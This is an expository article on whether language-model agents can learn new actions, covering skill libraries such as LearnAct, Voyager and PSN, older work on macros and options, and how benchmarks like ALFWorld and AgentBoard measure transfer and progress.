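# Can language-model agents learn new actions from experience? Tool creation, skill libraries and how they are tested

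## What an agent's action set is and what it means to extend it

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses operations to carry out on a web page, a file system, a simulated kitchen or a robot arm. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into operations, runs them and returns the results. Designers usually fix the list of operations in advance. Since 2023, researchers have also built agents that add to the list themselves by writing procedures, storing them under names and calling them on later tasks. The stored procedures form a library.

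The field is young and its vocabulary has not settled. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveyed 124 papers on libraries of this kind that had appeared by the end of May 2026, 103 of them from that year. It found the word "skill" used for at least six different things, from Python functions to changes in a model's weights. The empirical question is whether an agent that extends its own action set gets better at tasks it has not met, or only collects notes on the ones it has.

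### The loop and its notation

An agent works in a loop. The harness gives the model an observation, such as a kitchen with a closed cabinet and a sink. The model outputs an action, such as opening the cabinet. The harness performs the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until the agent completes the task or runs out of steps. A trajectory is the ordered record of observations, actions and results from one attempt.

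Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Large Language Model Agents through Action Learning*, write this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. (Their own system, LearnAct, creates actions and repairs them after failed attempts.) The process is a tuple ⟨S, O, A, T, R⟩. S is the set of states the world can be in, O the set of observations and A the set of actions. The function T: S × A → S gives the state that follows when the agent takes an action in a state. R gives a reward of 1 if the agent has solved the task and 0 otherwise. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees observations and never the state itself: the mug inside a closed cabinet belongs to the state, but no observation mentions it until the agent opens the door. At step t the agent G picks

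a_t = G(π, E, h_t)

where π is the policy prompt (standing instructions, including a description of each action), E is the problem, and h_t = [o₁, a₁, …, o_t] is the trajectory so far. An action can run only if it belongs to A. Even then it may have no effect, because some precondition does not hold.

To extend the action set, call the designers' original list A₀, the base action set, and call the procedures the agent has written A′, the learned actions. The prompt has to grow as well, from π₀ to π₀ + π_A′, since a model will hardly call a function that its prompt never mentions. The agent's choice becomes

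a_t = G(π₀ + π_A′, E, h_t), with a_t ∈ A₀ ∪ A′.

One of Zhao and colleagues' test problems, in which a robot arm rearranges toy blocks, shows both additions. The base actions are to pick up a block from the table, put one down, stack one on another and unstack it. From these, LearnAct produced two Python functions, one that dismantles a tower down to a given block and one that builds a tower from a list. An agent can then turn a tower of three blocks upside down in two calls. This takes fewer decisions but not fewer movements, since the two calls run eight base actions, and six would be enough if the middle block went straight to its new place instead of onto the table first.

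The instructions for using a function are a separate source of error. According to LearnAct's written description of its tower-building function, the last block in the list goes on top, but the code puts the first one there. The worked example beside it in the prompt has the correct order. An agent that relied on the description alone would build the tower upside down, even though the function works.

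### Act, ReAct and Reflexion

The baselines are agents without learned actions. The simplest is Act, in which the prompt contains one or more example trajectories and the model responds to each observation directly with an action.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) also formally widened the action set by adding a "think" step. The set grew from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. An element of L is a thought, for instance that mugs tend to be in cabinets and the agent should check those first. A thought only adds text to the context from which the model chooses its next action. It doesn't change the environment or return an observation, and it is gone when the attempt ends.

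Yao and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, with Google's PaLM-540B model and 134 games, none of which had supplied the examples. They built six prompts from different pairs of example trajectories. With thoughts, the model solved 71% of the games using the best prompt and 48% using the worst. Without thoughts, it solved 45% using the best prompt. The choice of examples alone therefore changed the result by 23 percentage points, almost as much as the thoughts did. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed ReAct's success on tasks like ALFWorld to the similarity between the examples and the test task, not to the interleaving of thoughts and actions. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms affected the results. A learned action usually enters the prompt with its own worked example, so a comparison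 is fair only if the baseline's examples are as close to the test task.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has the model read its own trajectory after a failure and write a short lesson about what went wrong, which is added to the prompt for the next attempt. The memory holds only the latest few lessons, usually one to three, and the model's weights don't change. In ALFWorld, a crude rule triggered the lesson-writing when the agent had repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions. ReAct with Reflexion solved 130 of the 134 tasks across a dozen rounds of retries, while ReAct with plain retries stopped improving at around the sixth or seventh round. A task counts as solved once any attempt at it succeeds, so this result is not comparable with the 71% above.

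The lessons also tend to fit only one task. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the lesson is that the desk lamp is on desk 1, which helps only on the next try in the same room. To use Reflexion as a baseline on unseen problems, they changed it to write general advice: locate the object, go to where it can be cleaned, clean it, and put it away. In their results, "Reflexion" means this altered version.

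### Where experience can be kept

Reflexion keeps experience as text in the prompt. Text takes few resources, people can read it, and it is easy to transfer between models. But Li points out that nobody can test a lesson directly; the only evidence is whether later tasks go better.

The second place is executable code, where learned actions are stored. The harness can run a function before adding it to the library, a person or a model can change a single line, and a verifier (a program that checks whether a task was completed) can check the outcome. However, the function needs the same runtime and base actions anywhere it is used.

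An agent may also keep whole trajectories and retrieve a suitable one when a new task arrives. It then doesn't have to decide what the lesson was, but the record it keeps is long and unprocessed. Shinn and colleagues made a small comparison on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. The agent scored 8 points higher when its prompt included both its most recent trajectory and a written lesson than when it included only the trajectory. The agent was retrying questions it had already got wrong, so the result is little evidence of how much a lesson helps with new ones.

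The fourth place to store experience is the model's weights. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 trajectories that ended in correct answers, again on HotpotQA. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method they tried on the 62-billion-parameter one. Experience stored in weights takes up no space in the prompt, but a person cannot read it, and it works only in a compatible base model.

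Some formats fit more than one of these places. A skill file, for example, is a folder of written instructions with optional scripts, which the agent loads when it judges them relevant. The form of a stored item also doesn't determine whether the agent learned it. A Python function that the developers supplied is an ordinary tool, but in Li's account the same function counts as a skill if the agent proposed it, revised it after use and maintains it in a changing library.

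### What a learned action can and cannot add

If a learned action only calls base actions and computes things from observations the agent already has, the agent could reach the same state by running those base actions one by one. Adding such actions therefore leaves the set of reachable states unchanged: it is the same under A₀ ∪ A′ as under A₀. The learned actions only reduce the number of choices the model must make. This can still turn failure into success, because harnesses cap the number of steps and the model can make a mistake at each choice.

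The argument holds only if the function can do nothing except call base actions. If the harness lets the agent's code open a network connection or write to the disk, and no base action can, a learned action can reach states that the base actions could not. A household agent limited to "go to", "open" and "take" cannot find out what is in a locked pantry, but one that can also run arbitrary code might query the pantry's inventory system. If the base action set includes "run this program", however, the agent could already do almost anything a computer can do, and storing a function only saves the agent from having to rewrite it.

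### Macro-actions, options and DreamCoder

The same distinction appeared in planning research fifty years ago. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) extended STRIPS, a planner for a mobile robot that pushed boxes between rooms. After STRIPS solved a problem, the new system replaced the particular boxes and doors in the plan with parameters and stored the result as a "macro action", which later plans could use in whole or in part. They ran a series of five problems with and without macros. Macros reduced the time slightly on the third problem, from 7 minutes 3 seconds to 6 minutes 34 seconds, and much more on the fourth, from 14 minutes 9 seconds to 4 minutes 37 seconds. The fifth needed a plan of eleven operations across four rooms, which STRIPS found in a little over nine minutes with macros and could not find without them. The robot could make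 the same movements in both conditions, so the plan was possible even when the search failed to find it.

A classical macro is a fixed sequence of actions. Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, generalised macros to options. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defined an option as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩, where I is the initiation set of states in which the option may start, π is the policy that picks actions while it runs, and β is the termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state. In the paper's example, an option for opening a door is available where there is a door, its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and it ends when the door is open. An ordinary action is an option that always lasts one step, so a planner can use both in the same plan.

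A learned action that checks observations with "if" and "while" behaves like an option. The two block-stacking functions don't use observations, so they are closer to macros. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts the option triple for language-model agents as (C, π, T, R), where C is when the skill applies, π is its policy and T is when it ends. It adds R, a callable interface with a name, parameters and return values. An option doesn't need this interface because a higher-level policy selects it implicitly, but a language model has to call a skill by name.

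*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to writing programs. The system receives a few examples of inputs and outputs and searches for a program that fits them. It works in cycles, first trying to solve the training tasks, then turning fragments that its solutions share into new library functions, and then training a neural network to predict which functions a given task will need. It chooses library functions to minimise the length of the library plus the length of all the solutions rewritten with it. Adding a function that shortens many solutions reduces this total, but adding one that appears in a single solution generally does not.

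A library of functions built from an agent's starting primitives can't express any program that the primitives couldn't, but it can make programs findable that would otherwise be out of reach in practice. DreamCoder built a library of about 20 functions from 109 tasks on lists of numbers. With this library, it took under ten minutes to find a list-sorting program that uses five function calls. The same program has 32 calls when written in the starting primitives, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years.

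### Reliability and the price of a large library

Shorter search is only part of the case for learned actions, because a language model does not enumerate programs. The other part is reliability. Jiang and colleagues argue that a skill checked in several contexts should be more dependable than a plan made up on the spot, just as a tested library function is more dependable than code written inline.

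Suppose a task takes twelve steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If errors are independent and any error makes the task fail, the agent finishes with probability 0.95¹², or 54%. If the agent instead uses three learned actions of four steps each, tested until each works 97% of the time, the probability rises to 0.97³, or 91%.

This gain comes from testing the function, not from grouping the steps. If each step still succeeds 95% of the time, a group of four succeeds 81% of the time, and three such groups bring the agent back to 54%. Testing has to raise the success rate of each step inside the function to about 99.2%. That is plausible where the errors were the model's own (a misspelt object, a cabinet it forgot to open) and code can permanently prevent them, but less plausible where the environment is unpredictable. Real agents also recover from some mistakes, so the 54%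 is probably too low for many tasks.

Each function in the library is also another option that the agent can choose wrongly. Writing about puzzle-solving programs in 1989, Iba noted that macros shorten the path to a solution but increase the number of branches at each point, and concluded that a program should be selective about acquiring them. Ellis and colleagues put the difficulty of search at roughly breadth (the number of available actions) to the power of depth (the number of steps). With ten base actions and a twelve-step plan, there are 10¹² possibilities. Adding three learned actions that cut the plan to three calls reduces this to 13³, or 2,197. But on a task where none of the three is useful, the plan still has twelve steps and the search grows to 13¹², about 23 times its original size.

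For this reason, the older systems deleted some of what they learned. STRIPS had two macros left after its five problems, because it had erased three that were contained in longer ones. PRODIGY was a planner that learned rules to guide its search. *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) states the general condition that the total benefit of a piece of learned knowledge must exceed the total effort of testing whether it applies.

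Adding actions makes a language model's prompts longer and makes it more likely to confuse actions with similar descriptions. Li reports that when agents select from a flat, unorganised collection, performance can start to decline somewhere between tens and hundreds of skills, though the threshold varies between studies. In the twelve-step chore, if one wrong choice of function makes the whole task fail, the agent loses its entire advantage once it chooses wrongly about 16% of the time.

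### Five transfer distances

A skill library is more useful the further from its original task it still helps. Suppose an agent wrote its learned actions while washing a mug and putting it on a shelf in one kitchen. Researchers can then test the agent at five distances from that task.

| Transfer distance | What changes | Household example |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | Nothing; the agent tries again | The same mug, in the same place in the same kitchen |
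| New instance | Objects, places or layout, but not the kind of task | Washing a plate in another kitchen |
| New task type | The goal, and so the order of steps | Heating a potato, with the stored "find and take" action |
| New environment | The world and often the base actions | A different household simulator, where opening a cabinet means grasping its handle first |
| New model | The language model that uses the library | A smaller model washes the mug with functions that a larger one wrote |

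Reflexion's score of 130 out of 134 was measured on the same tasks the agent had learned from. The STRIPS macros were tested on problems further from the original. The second problem had different rooms and boxes, which makes it a new instance, except that it also had one extra room to cross. The third had a different goal, getting through a closed door, which makes it a new task type. The first four distances form a rough scale, but a change of model can accompany any of them. Zhao and colleagues changed both the model and the instances when they had GPT-4 write the actions and then tested GPT-3.5 Turbo with them on unseen instances.

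## Voyager: a library of programs written while playing Minecraft

Voyager was the first widely known language-model agent to build up a library of its own programs. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) connected GPT-4 to Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials from a randomly generated world and turn them into tools. The game has no set goal, but its tools form a technology tree in which mining stone requires at least a wooden pickaxe, mining iron ore at least a stone one, and mining diamond at least an iron one. The agent stored what it learned in a library of JavaScript functions, while the model's weights stayed fixed.

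### The base actions

GPT-4 controlled the Minecraft character by writing programs, without pressing keys or seeing the screen. The programs called Mineflayer, a JavaScript interface with commands for walking to a position, equipping an item or sleeping in a bed. Wang and colleagues used these commands to write eight helper functions by hand. The functions explore until some condition holds, mine a block, craft, place or smelt an item, kill a creature, and move items into or out of a chest. For example, `mineBlock(bot, "stone", 3)` finds up to three stone blocks within a distance of 32, walks to them, mines them and picks up what drops.

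The base actions already handled pathfinding, digging and fighting, so the agent mainly had to work out which items to get, in which order, and what to do when one was missing.

### From a proposed task to a stored program

Each cycle starts with the automatic curriculum, in which GPT-4 receives the character's inventory, health, position and surroundings, along with lists of completed and failed tasks, and proposes one task that should be novel but not too hard. GPT-4 then writes a program, the harness runs it, and any error messages and game messages go into the next prompt. In a step called self-verification, a separate GPT-4 call compares the task with the character's resulting state, decides whether the program succeeded and, if it did not, suggests what to change. After four failed rounds the agent moves on, though the curriculum may propose the task again later.

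One of the programs was meant to craft a stone shovel. An early version ran out of materials and returned two messages saying that the character needed two more planks to make sticks, and two more sticks to make the shovel. GPT-4 revised the program to count the sticks first. If there are too few, the new version counts the planks, and if there are too few of those as well, it chops an acacia log and cuts it into planks. The messages helped considerably. Wang and colleagues had built them into the harness's helper functions, which list the missing ingredients and their quantities when crafting fails.

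Once the critic accepts a program, GPT-3.5 writes a description of it in at most six sentences. An embedding model turns the description into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and the harness stores the code under that vector. For each new task, GPT-3.5 writes general advice on how to do it. The harness embeds this advice together with the latest game feedback and puts the five programs with the most similar descriptions into GPT-4's prompt. In a check of 309 retrievals, the right program was among the five 96.5% of the time and in first place 80.2% of the time.

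The programs GPT-4 writes can call the ones it has retrieved. For example, the stored function `mineCobblestone` checks the inventory for a wooden pickaxe and, if there is none, calls `craftWoodenPickaxe`, which is also a learned action. Furnaces are made from cobblestone, and a function for smelting iron calls `craftFurnace` if the character isn't carrying one.

The stored programs are less general than intended. Voyager prompts GPT-4 to write generic functions that make no strong assumptions about the inventory, but `smeltFiveRawIron` always smelts five pieces and never checks whether the character has any iron or coal.

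### The comparison with other agents

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT, a program that splits a goal into subgoals and works through them. None of these three was made for Minecraft, so the researchers had to adapt them. Each agent had three runs of 160 prompting iterations, or rounds of writing a program. Voyager collected 58, 63 and 67 different items, and AutoGPT collected 11, 22 and 25. ReAct and Reflexion never collected more than five.

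On the technology tree, Voyager made its first wooden tool after 6 iterations on average and AutoGPT after 92. The paper's headline figure of 15.3 times faster comes from this comparison. Voyager took 21 iterations to make an iron tool, and AutoGPT took 135. Voyager made a diamond tool in one of three runs, and no other agent made one.

Very little of this lead comes from the library. Without it, Voyager needed 7 iterations for a wooden tool, 9 for a stone one and 29 for an iron one. With the library, the stone tool took two iterations more and the iron tool took 21 in total. The iron figures varied by about 7 iterations between runs with the library and 11 without it, so three runs are too few to reliably distinguish 21 from 29. The version without a library never reached diamond, but the full version did so only once. In the exploration runs, the version without a library tended to stop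 finding new items in the later stages, when one would expect stored programs to matter most.

Other parts of the system had larger effects. When Wang and colleagues replaced the curriculum with random picks from a list of 101 items, the agent found 93% fewer items, since it might be asked for an advanced item before it had any tools. The agent found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the programs as when GPT-3.5 did.

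Removing self-verification cut the number of items discovered by 73%. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents that act in the physical world, cites this as evidence that the acceptance test affects what an agent learns to reuse. But the ablation doesn't isolate that effect. Without self-verification, the agent couldn't tell when it had finished a task, so it spent four iterations on every task, even if the first program had worked. At that rate, 160 iterations cover only 40 tasks. Some of the 73% drop therefore comes from wasted iterations, and it is unknown how much comes from bad programs entering the library.

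### The library in a new world

The best evidence for the library comes from a separate test in which Wang and colleagues put the character in a newly generated world with an empty inventory and gave the agent four tasks it had not done before. Each method had three attempts per task and at most 50 iterations per attempt. The table gives the average number of iterations, with the number of successful attempts in brackets.

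| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Reflexion, AutoGPT | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1/3) | 30 (1/3) | none (0/3) | 30 (2/3) |
| Voyager without its library | 36 (2/3) | 30 (3/3) | 27 (3/3) | 26 (3/3) |
| Voyager | 19 (3/3) | 18 (3/3) | 21 (3/3) | 18 (3/3) |

Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without the library and in all 12 with it. The library therefore mostly saved time, reducing the number of iterations by 22% to 47% depending on the task. AutoGPT had no successes without the library and four with it, which suggests that the stored programs are of some use to agents other than the one that wrote them.

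The saving leaves out what the library cost to build. It averages about 11 iterations per task, so a library built in one run of 160 iterations would have to serve about 15 such tasks before it paid for itself. (The learning run also produced a lot of items, of course, so this is a harsh way of counting.)

The tasks were new but closely resembled ones Voyager had already done. In one of its three learning runs, it had made a diamond sword, smelted gold and built a clock. A clock and a compass both take redstone and four ingots, gold for the clock and iron for the compass. In the other two runs, it had filled a bucket with water. The transfer distance is therefore somewhere between a new instance of a task type and a new task type, in a world with the same rules.

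### What Minecraft made easy

Minecraft's crafting recipes build on one another. An iron pickaxe needs sticks, which need planks, which need logs, and it also needs a furnace, which needs cobblestone. The program for one item therefore becomes a step in the program for the next. Tasks on websites or in spreadsheets don't necessarily build on one another this way, so a skill library may be less useful there.

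Success is also easy to check, partly because the curriculum prompt ruled out placing, building, planting and trading tasks, whose success can't be judged from the character's status. When Voyager did build a house, people had to act as critic or curriculum because the GPT-4 of the time could not take images. *VoyagerVision* (2025) later added visual input.

Even on the permitted tasks, the critic could be wrong. In one example in its prompt, a full hunger bar counts as proof that the character has eaten, and in another, rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof that it has killed a zombie. A character that was already full, or already carrying rotten flesh, could pass without doing anything. Wang and colleagues report that the critic also made the opposite error, sometimes failing to recognise spider string as a sign that the character had beaten a spider.

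Voyager also benefited from what GPT-4 already knew. *Lomekwi* (2026), a paper on how agents discover tools, splits a discovery into parts. To find out how to get rotten flesh, an agent has to encounter a zombie, recognise that zombies drop rotten flesh, and kill one. The second part was trivial for Voyager because GPT-4 had learned it in pretraining.

*ADAM* (Yu and Lu, 2024) tested this kind of dependence by changing the crafting recipes so that the game no longer matched online descriptions of it. Its agent starts with hand-written actions whose names are hidden from it, and finds out by experiment which items each action requires. It still obtained diamonds, while the other methods in the comparison got no further than raw iron within the step limit. ADAM doesn't write new actions, so this result is more about knowledge of recipes than about libraries, but it does suggest that Voyager's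 speed would not carry over to a game that nobody had written about.

A defender of Voyager can reply that all of this applies equally to the version without a library, which had the same model, helpers, feedback and knowledge of recipes. The library therefore accounts for the gap between the last two rows of the table, though it may have helped because the recipes are nested.

But the reply seems right to me only for the saving in the new world, not for the 15.3. It also doesn't explain how the library helped. GPT-4 can call a retrieved program as an action, but the program is also a worked example in the prompt, and examples alone can change an agent's score a lot, as they did for ReAct. The table could look the same if GPT-4 had copied lines from the five programs and never called one.

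### Agents of this design in 2025 and 2026

Voyager's 2023 results did not change much with a newer model. In *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks*, Shi, Yuan and Liu (2026) ran Voyager's published code six times with GPT-5-mini. Voyager took 6 iterations to reach a wooden tool and 34 to reach an iron one, and it made a diamond tool in two of the six runs. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open-weight model, it made one in one of six runs. Both models are small by late-2026 standards, so a frontier model might well do better.

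PSN differs from Voyager mainly in what happens to a program after it is stored. Voyager adds programs but doesn't repair old ones. In their survey, Jiang and colleagues judge that it only partly covers evaluating and updating skills. When a task fails in PSN, a model traces which stored programs ran and edits the ones at fault. It edits programs with a good record less often. PSN made a diamond tool in all six runs with each model, taking 35 iterations on average with GPT-5-mini. Without the repair step, it failed to make one in all three runs. The comparison with Voyager did not hold compute equal, since PSN used about 107,000 tokens per task and Voyager about 30,000.

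Shi and colleagues also cast doubt on two of Wang and colleagues' original claims. One was that a library of programs alleviates catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities as a system learns new ones. But when Shi and colleagues kept retesting tasks that Voyager had mastered, its success on them dropped quickly as it learned more. Stored code doesn't decay, so my guess is that similar programs crowd one another out of the five places in the prompt.

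The other claim is that Voyager builds complex programs out of simpler ones. In the runs with the Qwen model, hardly any stored program was called by another. That fits the idea that the library works largely as a set of examples, although GPT-4, a stronger model, may have written programs that call each other more often.

Storing code still seems to help in Minecraft. In *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of video games, an agent that saves and retrieves successful code scored 71.0 on Minecraft, compared with 50.0 for one that reflects and plans instead. The two agents differ in other ways too, so the library may not explain the whole gap. Programs written by people remain hard to beat. A hand-written library of 183 Minecraft programs, tested by Shi and colleagues, completed all 18 subgoal trials at the first attempt. PSN, with 30 programs it had learned itself, completed 67% at the first attempt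 and needed three attempts to reach 100%.

By late 2026, the parts of Voyager's loop had become common. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) lists execution feedback, code generation and even skill management as standard features of coding-agent frameworks. Some newer libraries have stricter requirements for new entries. Voyager stored a program after one success, as judged by one model call, whereas ASPIRE, one of the systems covered in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, adds a repair to its shared library only after a fresh verifier agent has reproduced the success on the original task.

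## ALFWorld and the robotic planning tasks as tests of learned actions

Voyager's test in a new world had only four tasks, in a game whose recipes build on one another. ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, has 134 test tasks, none of which depends on another. ReAct solved 71% of the game's tasks. Zhao and colleagues tested LearnAct on ALFWorld and on four planning puzzles in which a robot stacks blocks or mixes drinks. Many later papers on skill learning also report ALFWorld scores, so gaps in what the game tests affect their results too.

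### A household made of text

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) provides matching text games for household tasks designed for a simulated robot with a camera, one game for each task. The agent reads a description of a room and types commands. The 120 rooms are divided equally among kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. The six task types are putting an object somewhere, putting two of the same kind somewhere, examining an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it somewhere.

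The agent can go to a place, open or close it, take an object or put it down, switch on a lamp, and clean, heat or cool an object. Two other commands only inspect things. Going somewhere or heating something takes a single command, although the camera robot needs several movements for each. The designers had thus already combined some of the steps that an agent might have learned to combine itself.

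A program passes or fails each attempt by checking whether the agent has reached the goal. Shridhar and colleagues allowed 50 actions per attempt. If a command fails, the game returns "Nothing happens" without explaining why.

The run below is an illustration built from the game's commands and sentence templates. The goal is to "heat some apple and put it in cabinet".

| Step | Action | Result | Possible learned action |
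|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to countertop 1 | a knife and a mug, no apple | find and take |
| 2 | go to fridge 1 | the fridge is closed | find and take |
| 3 | open fridge 1 | an apple and a lettuce | find and take |
| 4 | take apple 1 from fridge 1 | the agent holds the apple | find and take |
| 5 | go to microwave 1 | the microwave is closed | heat |
| 6 | heat apple 1 with microwave 1 | the apple is hot | heat |
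| 7 | go to cabinet 1 | the cabinet is closed | put away |
| 8 | open cabinet 1 | the cabinet is empty | put away |
| 9 | put apple 1 in cabinet 1 | task solved | put away |

The first four steps are the most useful to replace. A function could visit each place in turn, open it if it is closed, and stop when the apple appears. The same function would serve all six task types. The search can be long. Shridhar and colleagues give the example of a living room with 21 drawers, where going to and opening every drawer would take 42 of the 50 actions.

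If the harness counts a call to the function as one action, the agent can search the whole room in one step, which an agent without the function can't do. Part of any gain would then come from a looser step limit.

A single function could also cover all nine steps. Shridhar and colleagues wrote a rule-based expert to train their own agent. It splits a heating task into six subgoals: find the object, pick it up, find the microwave, heat the object, find the destination and put the object there. They say such an expert is relatively straightforward to write. An agent with a function like this only has to copy the object and the destination from the goal sentence.

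### Four puzzles with preconditions

The planning tasks come from *AgentBoard*, a broader benchmark of language-model agents for which Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote 60 problems for four puzzles from automated planning. In Gripper, a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. In Blocksworld, an arm rearranges piles of blocks. In Barman, a robot mixes cocktails using a few containers, which it may have to clean between drinks. In Tyreworld, a robot pumps up new tyres and fits them to cars.

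Every action has preconditions. In Blocksworld, the arm can pick up a block from the table only if the arm is empty and nothing is on top of the block. It can put a held block on another block only if nothing is already on top of that second block. In Barman, the robot can clean a shaker only if it holds the shaker in one hand and nothing in the other.

A model that plans in everyday terms easily skips such steps. If it needs the bottom block of a tower, it tries to pick that block up and fails. The game returns a general reminder about restrictions without showing which one was violated, although the agent can use an action to list the valid moves. Voyager's helper functions gave much better feedback because they listed the missing ingredients. A learned action can solve the problem permanently by removing whatever is on top of a block before picking it up.

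Invalid actions are the typical visible failure, but they don't fully explain why models fail. In Ma and colleagues' results, 93.0% of GPT-4's actions in the puzzles were valid, yet it failed 38% of the problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 5% of the problems with 66.0% valid actions, while Llama3-70b solved 20% with only 40.1%. An invalid action only wastes a step, and even a long series of valid actions can bring the model no closer to a solution. A function that guarantees valid actions therefore helps only if it also puts them in a useful order.

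The Blocksworld prompt may have made matters worse. In its worked example, the game rejects an attempt to pick up a certain block and then lists that same move as valid.

### Success rate and progress rate

The success rate is the share of tasks that the agent completes within the step limit. It treats an agent that ends with a hot apple in its hand the same as one that never found the apple. Ma and colleagues therefore added a progress rate, which gives partial credit:

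r_t = max f(s_i, g), taken over all steps i from 0 to t

Here g is the goal, s_i is the state after step i, and f is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the state matches the goal. In the planning puzzles, f is the share of the goal's conditions that hold. If the goal is "block a on block b, block b on the table" and both blocks are on the table, f is 0.5. In ALFWorld, f is the share of hand-labelled subgoals that the agent has reached. The task of cleaning an egg and putting it in the microwave has four subgoals: opening the fridge, taking the egg, cleaning it and putting it in the microwave. An agent that has only opened the fridge gets 0.25. Because the formula takes the maximum, an agent keeps its credit even if it later undoes the work.

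Four of the paper's authors also rated 60 trajectories per task without seeing the automatic scores. Their ratings had a correlation above 0.95 with the progress rate on every task they checked.

A state with a higher progress rate can need more actions to reach the goal. Suppose the goal is a tower with block a on b and b on c. If a is already on b but b is on the table, one of the two conditions holds and the score is 0.5. The arm must take a off b before it can move b, so it needs six actions to finish. If all three blocks are on the table, the score is 0, but the arm needs only four actions.

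Progress and success can move in opposite directions. When Ma and colleagues added ReAct's thoughts to GPT-3.5 Turbo on ALFWorld, progress rose from 35.6% to 37.9%, while success fell from 17.2% to 8.2%. A learned action for finding objects could produce the same pattern if the agent kept failing at a later step, so a paper that reports only progress may overstate what its skill library achieved.

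### What "unseen" covers

ALFWorld has 3,553 training tasks and two test sets. The 140 "seen" tasks take place in rooms from the training set, but the objects differ in location and number. The 134 "unseen" tasks take place in new rooms with different furniture and layouts, though the pairing of object and destination may have appeared in training. Task types, commands and rules stay the same, so an unseen task is only a new instance on the scale of transfer distances. Zhao and colleagues also tested only new instances of the planning puzzles, using three problems of each puzzle for learning and the rest for testing.

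New rooms aren't reliably harder than familiar ones in ALFWorld's text version. BUTLER, a small neural network trained by Shridhar and colleagues, solved 91% of cooling tasks in unseen rooms and 76% in seen ones. It also did better in unseen rooms on cleaning tasks and on tasks with two objects. Each of these groups has only 17 to 31 tasks, so the differences are uncertain, but the text does leave out how a room looks, which is much of what makes it unfamiliar.

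A stricter test would keep a whole task type out of the learning phase. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *EvoMoSkill* with a system that writes skill files from failed attempts. It keeps one general file and several specialised ones, and a router adds at most one specialised file to the prompt for each task. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 18 lamp tasks using a library that had learned from no lamp tasks. It solved 15 of 17 two-object tasks when the library had learned from none of that type, and all 17 when learning had included them. The paper gives no score for the model without skills on these two types, so the model might have solved most of the tasks anyway. The two-object tasks are also not very different from doing a one-object task twice.

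### Scores in late 2026

In November 2026, Feng and colleagues reported results for five models on the 134 unseen tasks. A stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, wrote all the skill files. The middle column shows results with a single file that it wrote from examples and never revised. The last column shows results with a library that it revised after failures on 90 training tasks and that was not changed during the test.

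| Model | No skills | One file, never revised | Revised library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.6% | 84.3% | 95.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 61.2% | 69.4% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.2% | 59.7% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 59.7% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32.1% | 30.6% | 88.1% |

The middle column helps separate the benefit of GPT-5.6-Sol's general knowledge of household chores from the benefit of learning from failures. If the gain came only from general knowledge, a single file from GPT-5.6-Sol should have captured most of it, but for four of the five models it captured less than a third. Learning from failures seems to account for much of the rest. However, these skills are written instructions rather than functions the agent can call, so the table is evidence about stored experience in general and only indirectly about learned actions.

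Reinforcement learning can bring a small model to a similar level. *SkillForge* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B while updating a library of text skills, and reported 92.4% on ALFWorld. In the same comparison, an earlier system of this kind, SkillRL, scored 89.9%, and reinforcement learning without a library scored 77.6%. The library may not explain the whole gap, because Ge and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on successful attempts. They also trained each version only once.

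A strong model leaves little room to show further benefit. Claude Opus 4.6 fails 26 of the 134 tasks without skills and 6 with the library. The gain of 20 tasks is too large to be luck, but the next method could gain at most six more. If it solved five of those six and failed no task that was solved before, a result that lopsided would still occur by chance about 6% of the time, assuming each change is equally likely to go either way. Solving all six, again with no new failures, would lower this to 3%. A variant of the router in the same paper reached 97.0%, a difference of two tasks.

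Even the 26 failures may overstate how much learned skills could still help, because Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and newer models probably fail fewer tasks without them. Opus 4.6 with no skills already beats the 72.2% that LearnAct reached with GPT-4 in 2024. Small models can still improve a lot, since Qwen3.5-4B fails about two thirds of the tasks on its own, but a gain there may only mean that the library supplies abilities a larger model already has.

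### Why these tests persist, and what they leave out

The text games run quickly and need no graphics hardware. BUTLER trained on about six of them per second, compared with about one per second in the visual simulator. The games are also deterministic, so a stored function that worked once will work again from the same state, and a researcher can replay a failure to find the faulty line. There are only six task types, so a learned action has many chances to be reused.

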